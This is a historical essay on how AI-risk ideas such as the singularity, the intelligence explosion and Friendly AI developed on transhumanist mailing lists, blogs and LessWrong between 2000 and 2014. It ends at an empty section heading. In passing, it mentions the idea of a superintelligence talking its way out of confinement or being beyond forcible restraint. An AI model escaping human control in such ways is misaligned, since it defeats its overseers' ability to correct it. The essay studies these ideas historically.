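# How Mailing Lists, Blogs and Forums Spread and Changed AI Risk Ideas, 2000–2014

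## The mailing lists, blogs and forums, and who used them

Between about 2000 and 2014, most discussion of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence took place outside AI research, on a few mailing lists, blogs and forums. People there worked out or popularized many of the ideas the public now connects with the subject: that a machine could improve itself beyond human control, that an AI assigned to make paperclips might use up the world doing so, and that a sufficiently clever AI could talk its way out of confinement. Novelists, donors, philosophers, journalists and AI companies later picked up these ideas and often changed them. The four most important venues were, in order of appearance, the Extropians list, SL4, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and many of the same people wrote for all of them.

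The terms "superintelligence" and "existential risk" come up constantly. A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in a 2002 paper, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a plague that killed 95 percent of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt. A disaster that killed far fewer people would be one if it permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

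### The Extropians list

Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond present limits. Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, trace the movement to socialist scientists in Britain between the world wars and describe its later shift to the United States and toward liberalism. The Extropians were the movement's libertarian wing in the 1990s. Perry Metzger, a computer-security specialist, started their mailing list in 1991. Max More, the philosopher who ran the Extropy Institute, confirmed this in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* (2001).

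Traffic on the Extropians list varied widely. Tim May, a founder of the neighbouring Cypherpunks list on cryptography and privacy, recalled in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996) that for most of 1993 the Extropians wrote more each day than the Cypherpunks did. The managers tried rating posters and rationing their posts, but by May's account both did more harm than the noise. May and Metzger had left by early 1994. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (1994), the list's own count, gives 24 messages from 21 people for part of late May and early June that year, and by January 1996 May had heard that traffic was below one message a day. It later recovered, and the public archive, which begins in 1996, holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day.

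The list's first years are missing from the public record, which makes it hard to find the earliest statement of an idea. At first members paid to belong, and the rules forbade them to copy posts to anyone else. In June 1999 a longtime member, Harvey Newstrom, mentioned that nobody had archived the early days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19 and already a heavy contributor, answered in *Re: Nextropians* (1999), an anguished message, much of it in capitals, that compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. In reply, More told him to relax because he had practically all of it himself, back to 1991 or 1992. But his copy was private, so "first" in the history of these ideas often means first among the messages that the public can still read.

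The exchange also shows how email kept claims and objections together in the archive, since subscribers who disagreed would quote the offending lines and answer underneath. Yudkowsky's reply turned Newstrom's remark about archiving into a story of wanton destruction, but the correction appears a message or two later. Few outsiders read that far, because they had to subscribe first and then search dozens of messages a day for the good threads, which were not marked.

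### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a more purposeful list. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) invited Extropians to apply for a restricted list whose members would work to bring about the Singularity, which here meant roughly the arrival of minds greater than human ones, as fast as possible. The announcement repeated three complaints about the Extropians list: too little talk of what to do now, too few people with the means to do anything, and too many poor posts. The new list's charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to argue about those was to do so on the Extropians list. Members had to treat each other's posts as semi-confidential unless the author marked them public, so this list is another gap in the record.

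SL4 came next. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate without alarm. Members discussed transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. The archive holds about 21,000 messages, around a sixth of the Extropians total. A list with that name presumably attracted few people who doubted that superintelligence was possible, so its archive is a better record of disputes among believers than of disputes with sceptics.

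The Singularity Institute dates from the same months. In May 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with Yudkowsky about starting a group devoted to AI safety. The three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as a nonprofit that July, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For several years it did little beyond supporting Yudkowsky's own research. Yudkowsky ran the mailing list, wrote many of the texts that its members discussed, and worked for the nonprofit that depended on the arguments in those texts. The texts reached readers without going through an editor or referee, and most of the first readers had signed up to hear the arguments, though that is no reason to think the arguments wrong.

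### From a blog to a forum

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Its stated subject was human error and how to avoid it, and AI became a topic later and gradually. An early list of 21 contributors, reproduced in Rice's timeline, includes the five people who appear most often in this history: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Hal Finney. Hanson and Yudkowsky did most of the writing. For long stretches Yudkowsky posted almost daily, on probability, cognitive bias, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI, and readers came to call these essays the Sequences.

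Each blog post has a title, an address and one author, so other people can link to it, and they did. Most readers don't think of linking to a comment far down the page, so an objection made there seldom spreads with the post. An idea that had spent years on the Extropians mailing list as one side of an argument could now circulate as a finished essay.

LessWrong opened in February 2009 as an offshoot, seeded with Yudkowsky's old posts, and from 5 March ordinary members could write posts too. It added voting on posts and comments, which determined what later visitors saw first. It also added a wiki, begun on 12 March, with short definitions of the community's terms, which newcomers could learn without the arguments behind them. Regulars had a new expectation too, that newcomers would read the Sequences, hundreds of essays long, before reopening old questions. AI was not supposed to be the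 main topic, and Rice mentions an early ban on discussing the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are designed to be and remain good for humanity. The ban did not last. Within a few years LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4, where almost no one was posting by then.

LessWrong members were expected to read the Sequences, but most had not read them all. In *2014 Survey Results*, the report on that year's poll of LessWrong readers, 28.4 percent of respondents said they had read all or almost all of the Sequences. Another 18 percent had read some but less than a quarter, and 7.1 percent learned from the questionnaire that the Sequences existed. So a member who explained one of Yudkowsky's arguments to a friend in 2014 may well have learned it from a comment thread, a wiki entry or another friend.

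### Who took part

A lay community, in the sense used from here on, is a group discussing AI risk whose members mostly had no research post or formal training in AI. The word "mostly" has to carry some weight, because the leading figures were a mixed lot:

- Yudkowsky had no university education and learned the subject by reading.
- Hanson had a bachelor's and a master's degree in physics and another master's in the conceptual foundations of science, had worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA, and held a doctorate in social science from Caltech.
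- Bostrom had studied AI along with philosophy, mathematics and logic in Gothenburg, joined the Extropians list in 1995, took a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000, and in 2005 became founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.
- Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, joined Bostrom there.
- Finney was a programmer who had helped to develop the encryption program PGP. CryptoCoinsNews counts him among the top experts who brought hard technical detail to the Extropians list.

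Some more famous people were loosely connected to the lists. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats a roster of notable members that includes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI as an academic field, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange. In *The Extropian Creed*, Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who also posted on these lists, named Minsky and Kurzweil as figures behind the movement. Membership is weak evidence of involvement, however, since many people subscribe to a list and never write to it.

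Experts and amateurs sometimes debated on equal terms. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on an essay about the singularity by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. Thirteen did, including Yudkowsky, who was then a teenager. Vinge replied, and the debate then moved to the Extropians list. Hanson published fifteen of the list posts. Meanwhile, philosophers and computer scientists were building an academic literature on "machine ethics", mostly about less powerful systems than those discussed on the list. These academics and the list's participants seldom cited each other.

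Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, ran the first survey of LessWrong's members in 2009 and received 166 responses. Yvain's *Survey Results* (2009) gives a median age of 25, and 160 of the 166 respondents were male. Among the 114 who had an opinion on the singularity, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's, a sizeable minority on a site built from Yudkowsky's essays. Later surveys were much larger, and the largest of the period, in 2013, drew 1,636 responses.

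| | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,503 |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| Students | 43.1% | 40.7% | 36.8% |
| In AI by profession | 3.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction | 18.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Feared a bioengineered pandemic most | 17.8% | 23.0% | 20.6% |
| Feared unfriendly AI most | 16.5% | 13.5% | 16.2% |

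The AI row shows that only 42 of 1,503 respondents in 2014 worked in AI, so LessWrong was a lay community on that subject. It was still an educated one. Nearly a third of respondents worked in practical computing, another 7.1 percent worked in academic computer science outside AI, and 7 percent held a doctorate. Many could follow a technical argument about software, but few had any professional reason to know how the AI systems of the day worked.

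A quarter of the 2014 respondents had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky had been publishing in instalments since 2010. Another 30.9 percent had come through links from elsewhere, and 14 percent had been around since Overcoming Bias.

The bottom row of the table, the share who picked AI as the worst danger, surprised people at the time. After the 2011 survey, one commenter thought it looked bad for the Singularity Institute that so many had read the Sequences and so few had picked AI. Another replied that if five-sixths had picked it, critics would have called that groupthink. Both had a point, and the figure is evidence against the later picture of a forum united in fear of AI. It is weaker evidence about how seriously members took the risk, since each person could name only one catastrophe. In 2014, members rated MIRI's mission 3.9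 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and its effectiveness 3.2.

The survey respondents were more often readers of the site than writers for it. Half of those in 2014 had never posted even a comment, and only 6.8 percent had ever written for the main section. The surveys were also voluntary, and the organizer of the 2012 survey knew people whose lives revolved around the community but who had never filled in the form.

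### Comparing one wording with another

A distortion here is a change, from one telling to the next, in what an idea claims or in how well supported it is said to be. To find one, a reader can compare the earliest surviving wording with later ones, in order of date, and check whether each pair makes the same claim, with the same confidence and on the same grounds.

The 2012 survey, for example, asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100, and readers discussed the answers as a ranking of existential risks. One of them pointed out that Bostrom had defined the term differently. Humanity could recover after losing 90 percent of its people, and it could also lose its future after 2100 or with most people still alive. The organizer used a deadline and a death toll because people had to be able to answer the question in a few seconds. Nobody meant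 to redefine the term, but a reader who knew it only from the survey would have learned a different concept.

Changes in how well a claim is supported are harder to spot, because the words may stay the same. A later writer might repeat a scenario, nearly verbatim, as a forecast when it was invented only to show that an outcome is possible. They might also drop the condition from an argument, or report one member's guess as what "researchers" believe. The text around the quoted sentence matters more here than the sentence itself, and how much of that text survives depends on the venue's format. Mailing lists are the best source for it, while wiki entries and newspaper paragraphs are the worst.

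Different wording doesn't by itself show that a view was misquoted, since people can put the same claim in many ways and authors can change their minds. Yudkowsky changed his more than once, so readers need the dates of the texts to avoid mistaking a view he abandoned for one that was misquoted. The earliest message about an idea on a list is also not always the idea's origin. As late as 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major earlier works on his subject to cite, although mathematicians and computer scientists had been publishing on machines that surpass their makers since the 1950s.

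## Three meanings of the singularity

Outsiders came to associate these communities with the word "singularity", but its users never agreed on its meaning. They applied it to at least three claims: that machines will design better machines in a runaway process, that nobody can foresee what will happen after minds smarter than ours arrive, and that technology as a whole is accelerating along a curve steady enough to plot. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

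### Good's explosion and Vinge's wall

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the runaway process in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). Once people have a good enough machine, he wrote, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

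Good returned to the idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

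Writers tend to shorten this passage when they retell it. In an extract from *Our Final Invention* published by Gizmodo, James Barrat notes that they almost always omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declares that human survival depends on building such a machine early. They often drop the condition about docility too, as Hanson did with ellipses when he quoted the passage in 1998. These cuts make Good seem like a neutral forecaster, when in 1965 he wanted the machine soon and knew that somebody would have to control it.

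The claim about prediction comes from Vernor Vinge and began as a problem in writing fiction. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives as its earliest citation a short piece by Vinge in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In it, Vinge complained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible, because otherwise the characters would include minds greater than the author's. He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote of "an opaque wall across the future".

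The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word in 1958, when he recalled talks with John von Neumann about progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge quoted the remark but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

Vinge's essay also contains the other two claims, so a reader could take any of the three meanings from it. He based his forecast of superhuman intelligence on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good, including the condition that the machine be docile, and wrote of an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He called superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and treated unpredictability as a consequence. He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If nobody could automate the design of better hardware,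 performance would level off.

### Kurzweil's curve, and some arithmetic

Ray Kurzweil argued for acceleration in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that under his "law of accelerating returns", each stage of biological or technological evolution supplies better methods for producing the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially.

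Exponential growth is fast, but it differs from an explosion. A quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten years and about a million in twenty. It is still finite at every date, and no year stands out from its neighbours.

If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, starting from one year, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into those two years, and the first ten, which again multiply the quantity by 1,024, finish about 17 hours before the end. With a constant doubling time, the quantity grows in proportion to its size (dx/dt = kx). With these shrinking doubling times, it grows in proportion to the square of its size (dx/dt = kx²) and reaches infinity at a definite time. Only the second curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense, and no physical process could follow it to the end.

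Good held that better machines would design better machines, but he gave no figure for how much better or how quickly, so his argument doesn't establish which curve applies. The process could slow down if each improvement made the next one harder to find. Vinge's claim doesn't imply any curve, because the point beyond which the future can't be predicted could come after slow growth as easily as after fast growth.

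Kurzweil's numbers fit the first, less extreme curve. In *Reinventing humanity*, he describes the rate of progress as doubling every decade, so the rate in 2100 is 1,024 times the rate in 2000. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 rate, which matches his figure of about 20,000. He also wrote that the first "20 years" of progress after 2000 would take 14 years and the next 20 only seven.

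Those last two figures are easy to misread. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess criticizes Kurzweil and restates the 14 and seven years as the times of successive doublings, "and so on". If the intervals really kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Under Kurzweil's rule of one doubling a decade, the third batch of "20 years" takes between four and five years, the fourth takes more than three, and progress never becomes infinite. Kurzweil also held that the exponent itself was growing, but that only makes the curve steeper. Correcting the misreading doesn't answer Bess's main objection, that exponential growth can't continue forever in practice.

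### The 1998 discussion

Bostrom, Hanson and others noticed the confusion early. When Hanson organized a discussion of Vinge's singularity concept in 1998, he complained that conversations about it wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists Good among those invited, but he was not one of the thirteen who commented.

Most of the criticism was aimed at the opaque wall. Bostrom separated Vinge's idea into three claims: very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability. He thought the third was a mistake and a "mental block". He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world afterwards, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that even a dominant AI would face limits that people already understood, such as the apparent impossibility of signalling faster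 than light. Hanson criticized the comparison of humans with goldfish. He wrote that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can and already know a good deal about minds in general.

Finney (1998) used a similar comparison with insects but drew a different conclusion. A butterfly that flies away from people has a crude model of them, but the model is right about what matters to the butterfly. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own.

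Other objections concerned speed. Max More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence. He doubted even more that one superintelligence could transform the world overnight, because it would need money, physical equipment and the cooperation of slower organizations. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved.

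Hanson argued that a faster processor cuts the cost of some kinds of production once, which raises output once but need not raise the growth rate after that. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he estimated from historical trends that a switch to much faster growth was roughly a century and a half away. He and Yudkowsky argued about speed at far greater length ten years later.

Vinge agreed with Peter McCluskey, another commenter, that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was its suggestion that something became infinite, which he had never meant. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before. He still leaned intuitively towards the stronger version, but admitted he had no decisive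 argument for it. He kept the word "singularity" because the alternative, "horizon", sounded too much like past changes, which people had been flexible enough to absorb (Vinge 1998, *Singularity*).

Hanson (1998) told the list in *Singularity* that the milder wording mostly satisfied him on predictability, and he then asked about timing. Vinge replied that a very abrupt takeoff was most likely, and that the next most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage complex software. These two outcomes are opposites, so Vinge was much less certain than his reputation suggests.

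Hanson gave up at this point, with the words "O.K. Uncle". As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and Vinge's dramatic views on timing were not part of the concept. Hanson had focused on Vinge to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky rejected this approach altogether, arguing that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, and that the proper subject was "Earth's Singularity". Critics can ask Vinge to define the word if it names his hypothesis, but his definition hardly matters if it names a coming event, which anyone may describe.

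Eight of the comments appeared in book form in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). By then, most people who knew the word "singularity" had learned it elsewhere.

### How the meanings merged

The meanings had begun to merge before any of these debates. A 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in *Analog*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, describes Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. This definition leaves out the superhuman minds that Vinge had described in *Omni* six years earlier, though the story attributes the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people.

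Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller brought back Good's feedback loop and Vinge's rupture as stages in a longer trend of accelerating change. His Singularity was a future period, around 2045, in which change would be so rapid and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. Machines would surpass people, people would merge with machines, and some would live on as software. But much of his evidence consisted of charts of past technological progress, such as falling chip prices. These charts were weak evidence that a machine could redesign itself, and even weaker evidence about whether anyone could foresee the result.

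The Singularity Summits then presented all the meanings under one name. The Singularity Institute held these conferences every year from 2006 to 2012, starting at Stanford with Kurzweil as the main attraction. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the novelist Cory Doctorow spoke that first year, as did sceptics such as Douglas Hofstadter. DeepMind's founders appeared in 2010. Audiences heard forecasts based on trend curves, warnings about runaway AI and hopes of living forever.

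Doctorow's (2007) column in the science fiction magazine Locus shows what could result when these meanings were mixed. He wrote that "Vernor Vinge's Singularity" arrives when people can upload their minds into software and run them faster. But Vinge's 1993 list of four routes to superhuman intelligence did not include uploading, and in 1998 he said that a conservative form of it would yield only a weak kind of superhumanity. Doctorow added that nothing would be predictable afterwards because everything would be possible, whereas Vinge's reason for unpredictability was that the minds in charge would be smarter than ours. In remarks that Canavan (2008) quoted, the novelist Charles Stross complained that writers had piled "extra cruft" on Vinge's idea until it became "magic pixie dust that could do anything".

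In September 2007, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to separate the meanings again. He sorted discussion of the singularity into three "schools" and gave each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School and main advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace ahead | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive |
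| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equal mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, so intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

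Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the Event Horizon school calls unpredictable. They also assume that progress keeps its old pace, which the Intelligence Explosion school denies. The strong claim of Yudkowsky's own school depends on a threshold. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others on average, a first improvement leads to about ten in all before the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the process keeps growing.

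This is the clearest analysis of the word that the lay community produced, but it isn't good history. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word, although Vinge had quoted von Neumann's use of it. The absolute unpredictability in the table is also stronger than the position Vinge had retreated to in 1998, in a discussion that Yudkowsky had joined. The scheme then changed as others summarized it. The LessWrong wiki describes the first school as observing that the rate of change of information technology "grows exponentially", but Yudkowsky's core claim was about technology in general, and he had kept exponential curves for the strong claim.

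### The rapture of the nerds

Yudkowsky also complained of a fourth meaning, which he called Apocalyptism. In his description, somebody reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and concludes that crazy nerds expect "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing". By then this meaning had a slogan, "the rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that Christ will take the faithful up from the earth in an event called the Rapture.

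People usually credit the slogan to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. His novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) has a slightly different wording, "the Rapture for nerds", and the SF Encyclopedia notes that the line is spoken by a character, who is mocking her enemies. Nine years later, Doctorow wrote in his column that MacLeod himself called the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds", which presented the character's insult as the author's own opinion. MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In the online conversation *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), Stross reported that MacLeod said he had picked it up elsewhere, but Stross couldn't remember where.

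The believers had their own version. Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 discussion offered "Techno-Rapture" as another name for the final stage of the Singularity. Williams (1999) reported in *On our way to the technorapture*, a review for the business magazine *Red Herring*, that Extropians used the term jokingly. Kazlev (2002), in *Technorapture*, defined the word seriously for a shared science fiction universe.

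The comparison fits some claims about the singularity better than others. It fits acceleration alone badly, because smooth acceleration involves no sudden departure and no salvation. It fits Kurzweil's version better, because he predicts an escape from death and gives a date, 2045, when he, born in 1948, would be 97. One participant in the 2012 conversation quoted Kevin Kelly of *Wired* as saying that people who predict utopia always expect it within their own lifetimes.

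Vinge's wall resembles religion in a different way. Sandberg objected that saying "we cannot predict anything" ended discussion, as "the Will of God" does for believers. This is a fair criticism of how people argued, but Vinge did not promise salvation, and his 1993 essay listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

Like the Rapture, Good's intelligence explosion is sudden and involves a being far greater than ourselves. But what happens next depends on how the machine works and what aims its designers gave it, not on anyone's faith. The comparison fits best when the claims are combined, so that the explosion comes soon, can't be stopped and turns out well for those who welcomed it. Some people on the mailing lists believed roughly that, including Yudkowsky, who in 1998 answered "Yes" to whether the Singularity was a good thing and "No" to whether anyone could avoid it.

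Vinge replied to him more candidly than any other defender did. He found Yudkowsky's case appealing and distrusted it for that reason. He said that successful ideologies had often paired "this is good" with "this is inevitable", whether or not their claims were true. He suspected that he had taken up the subject himself hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". But he added that such a claim is sometimes true, and then the only course is to watch what happens. A religious motive gives outsiders a reason to check the argument more carefully, but it does not settle whether a machine can improve its own design.

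Yudkowsky worried more about appearances. In a 1996 message about presenting the Singularity to outsiders, he advised fellow Extropians to leave their own name out where possible, since they were packaging the idea and "not the cult phenomenon". In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan still grouped Yudkowsky with a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus, as two examples of smart people who believe preposterous things. James Hughes, a sociologist and himself a transhumanist, accepted the resemblance to religion. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, he treats transhumanism as a modern form of very old hopes, which before the Enlightenment people could express only through religion, magic and spiritual practice.

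### Dropping the word

By the end of the decade, the word was also in the name of an institution with other interests. Singularity University, which began in a spare office on NASA's Silicon Valley campus, set out to tackle poverty, hunger, energy scarcity and climate change, according to a 2009 article that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced. These goals do not require superintelligence, an unpredictable future or exponential change.

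In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, and the following month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The immediate reason was that it had agreed to change its name as part of the sale, so that people would stop confusing it with the university. The institute went on working on the same problem, although the new name could be read as a disavowal of its old ideas.

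Its writers were already moving to narrower terms. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the economics of self-improving AI starts from Good's 1965 article and uses "intelligence explosion" throughout. Bostrom put "superintelligence" in the title of his 2014 book and avoided "singularity" there because he thought it had too many meanings and sounded too techno-utopian. "Intelligence explosion" has lasted as a research term because people can divide it into types. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions that need only better software, those that also need better chip designs, and those that need new chip factories as well, which would take the longest to build. The institute's new name has also been applied to earlier work. On Yudkowsky's website, a note above the 2007 essay on the three schools lists it as first published on the blog of the Machine Intelligence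 Research Institute, a name that wasn't used until 2013.

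## Why early enthusiasts stopped assuming superintelligence would be kind

In 1998, Yudkowsky called the Singularity good because he thought a mind far smarter than ours would see more clearly what was right and would then do it. By 2003, he believed that people who built such a mind without fully understanding how to make it moral would destroy the world by accident. Most of the community's later ideas about AI, including the paperclip maximizer, depend on that change of mind.

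### The case for hurrying

In a March 1999 debate about dates on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as his most realistic estimate for when a "seed AI", one built to improve itself, would leave humans behind. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, so he saw every delay as dangerous. Another member, Lyle Burkhead, told the group that they were as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. That December, Yudkowsky wrote that the purpose of AI was to bring about the next step into the future and end human history "before it gets ugly". He said nobody could know what the AIs would do afterwards, but it was "probably better" than relying on human minds until they blew themselves up.

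The Singularity Institute started out with the same aim. In September 2000 the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More asked whether it meant to research ways of dealing with machine intelligence or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." Ten years later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

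The young Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be right, but only hoped it would be kind. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role was to become or create its successors. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, another message from that year, Yudkowsky (1999) said he wanted to serve "the ultimate good" and hoped that this good would include endless growth for every human being.

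Some members of the list never shared his confidence. In a December 1998 exchange with Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if an act was objectively moral, people could rely on the beings that came after the Singularity "to be bound by the same reasoning". He admitted that if morality did not bind them, "we have a REAL problem". Bostrom answered that he was not at all certain superintelligence implied morality, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked.

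### The argument and its gap

Yudkowsky (2008) described his mistake in a series of Overcoming Bias posts, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. It had seemed obvious to him that more intelligence would bring more morality. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, on the site Read the Sequences, he recalls believing this because he had worked out his own ethics by thinking hard, and because nobody could explain even a simple puzzle about cooperation to a chimpanzee.

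By 1997 he also had what he considered a formal argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose that life has a meaning with probability p, and that if it has none, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of any action is then

p × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0.

If life has no meaning, every action has zero value, so that possibility can't affect which action is best, and a person may as well act as though life has meaning. Humans have argued about that meaning for thousands of years without finding it, so they should build a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who objects that the machine might wipe out humanity must believe either that doing so is right or that nothing is right, and if nothing is right, building the machine can't be wrong.

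The cancelling is valid if all outcomes have the same value when life has no meaning, whether or not that value is zero. But a person who would like to stay alive whether or not life has a meaning does not value those outcomes equally, so for that person the second term stays in the sum. Dan Fabulich had made much the same objection on the Extropians list in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Fabulich, 1999). He argued that goals can be real and matter to one person without having value for everyone, so "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" were not the only possibilities.

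The argument also has an unstated premise, which Yudkowsky later considered the main flaw. He had assumed that a line of reasoning that could compel every possible mind to act must be what humans mean by "right". Philosophers call a related view moral internalism, which holds that anyone who truly judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. Unless something like this is true, a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and have no interest in following it.

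In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he writes that his doubts began in 2000 with what looked like a small technicality. He realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless, which would give them a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably rather not die. In response, he began to consider how a programmer might write a "fallback morality" into an AI, in case the AI found none for itself. He says that working on the details slowly changed his mind, and that his reasons for starting hardly mattered.

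Yudkowsky wrote this account from memory and says in it that he found his old writings too painful to reread. The surviving messages support its main points. The 1998 exchange contains the premise, and Fabulich's message contains an objection to the step about meaning. The messages also show that others had already raised both objections, whereas Yudkowsky later described the decisive doubt as a thought that simply came to him.

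### What "Friendly" meant

The first long result of this work was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document of more than 270 pages that the institute published that June. It defines Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The capital letter marked "Friendly" as a technical term for what the machine did. Yudkowsky said explicitly that it did not imply a copy of the human instinct for friendship, so a Friendly machine did not have to be warm, chatty or polite.

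The definition covers systems far beyond human ability, so Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false. He also assumed, to be cautious, that nobody could restrain it by force, which left the design of its goals. One section of the book argues that selfishness is a product of evolution, so a machine would not have it by default. By the same reasoning, a machine would not be kind by default either.

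Yudkowsky did not try to list Friendly acts. He thought even "never kill a human" was too simple, because a doctor might give a lethal injection to a dying patient who had knowingly asked for it. He imagined a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and use that one. He wanted the AI to understand the purpose behind an instruction well enough to correct a programmer's mistake, and ideally to act well even if every programmer had misunderstood Friendliness. He kept some of his old hope that the machine would know better, but now thought engineers had to make that happen.

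Yudkowsky was soon dissatisfied with the book. In May 2003, he called it "confessedly incomplete" and wrote that creating a mind with a full human understanding of morality was "not a trivial thing". Bostrom made a similar point in a paper that year, using the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. By 2006, Yudkowsky could not think offhand of a single positive proposal in the book that he still believed correct. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

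### What people would want

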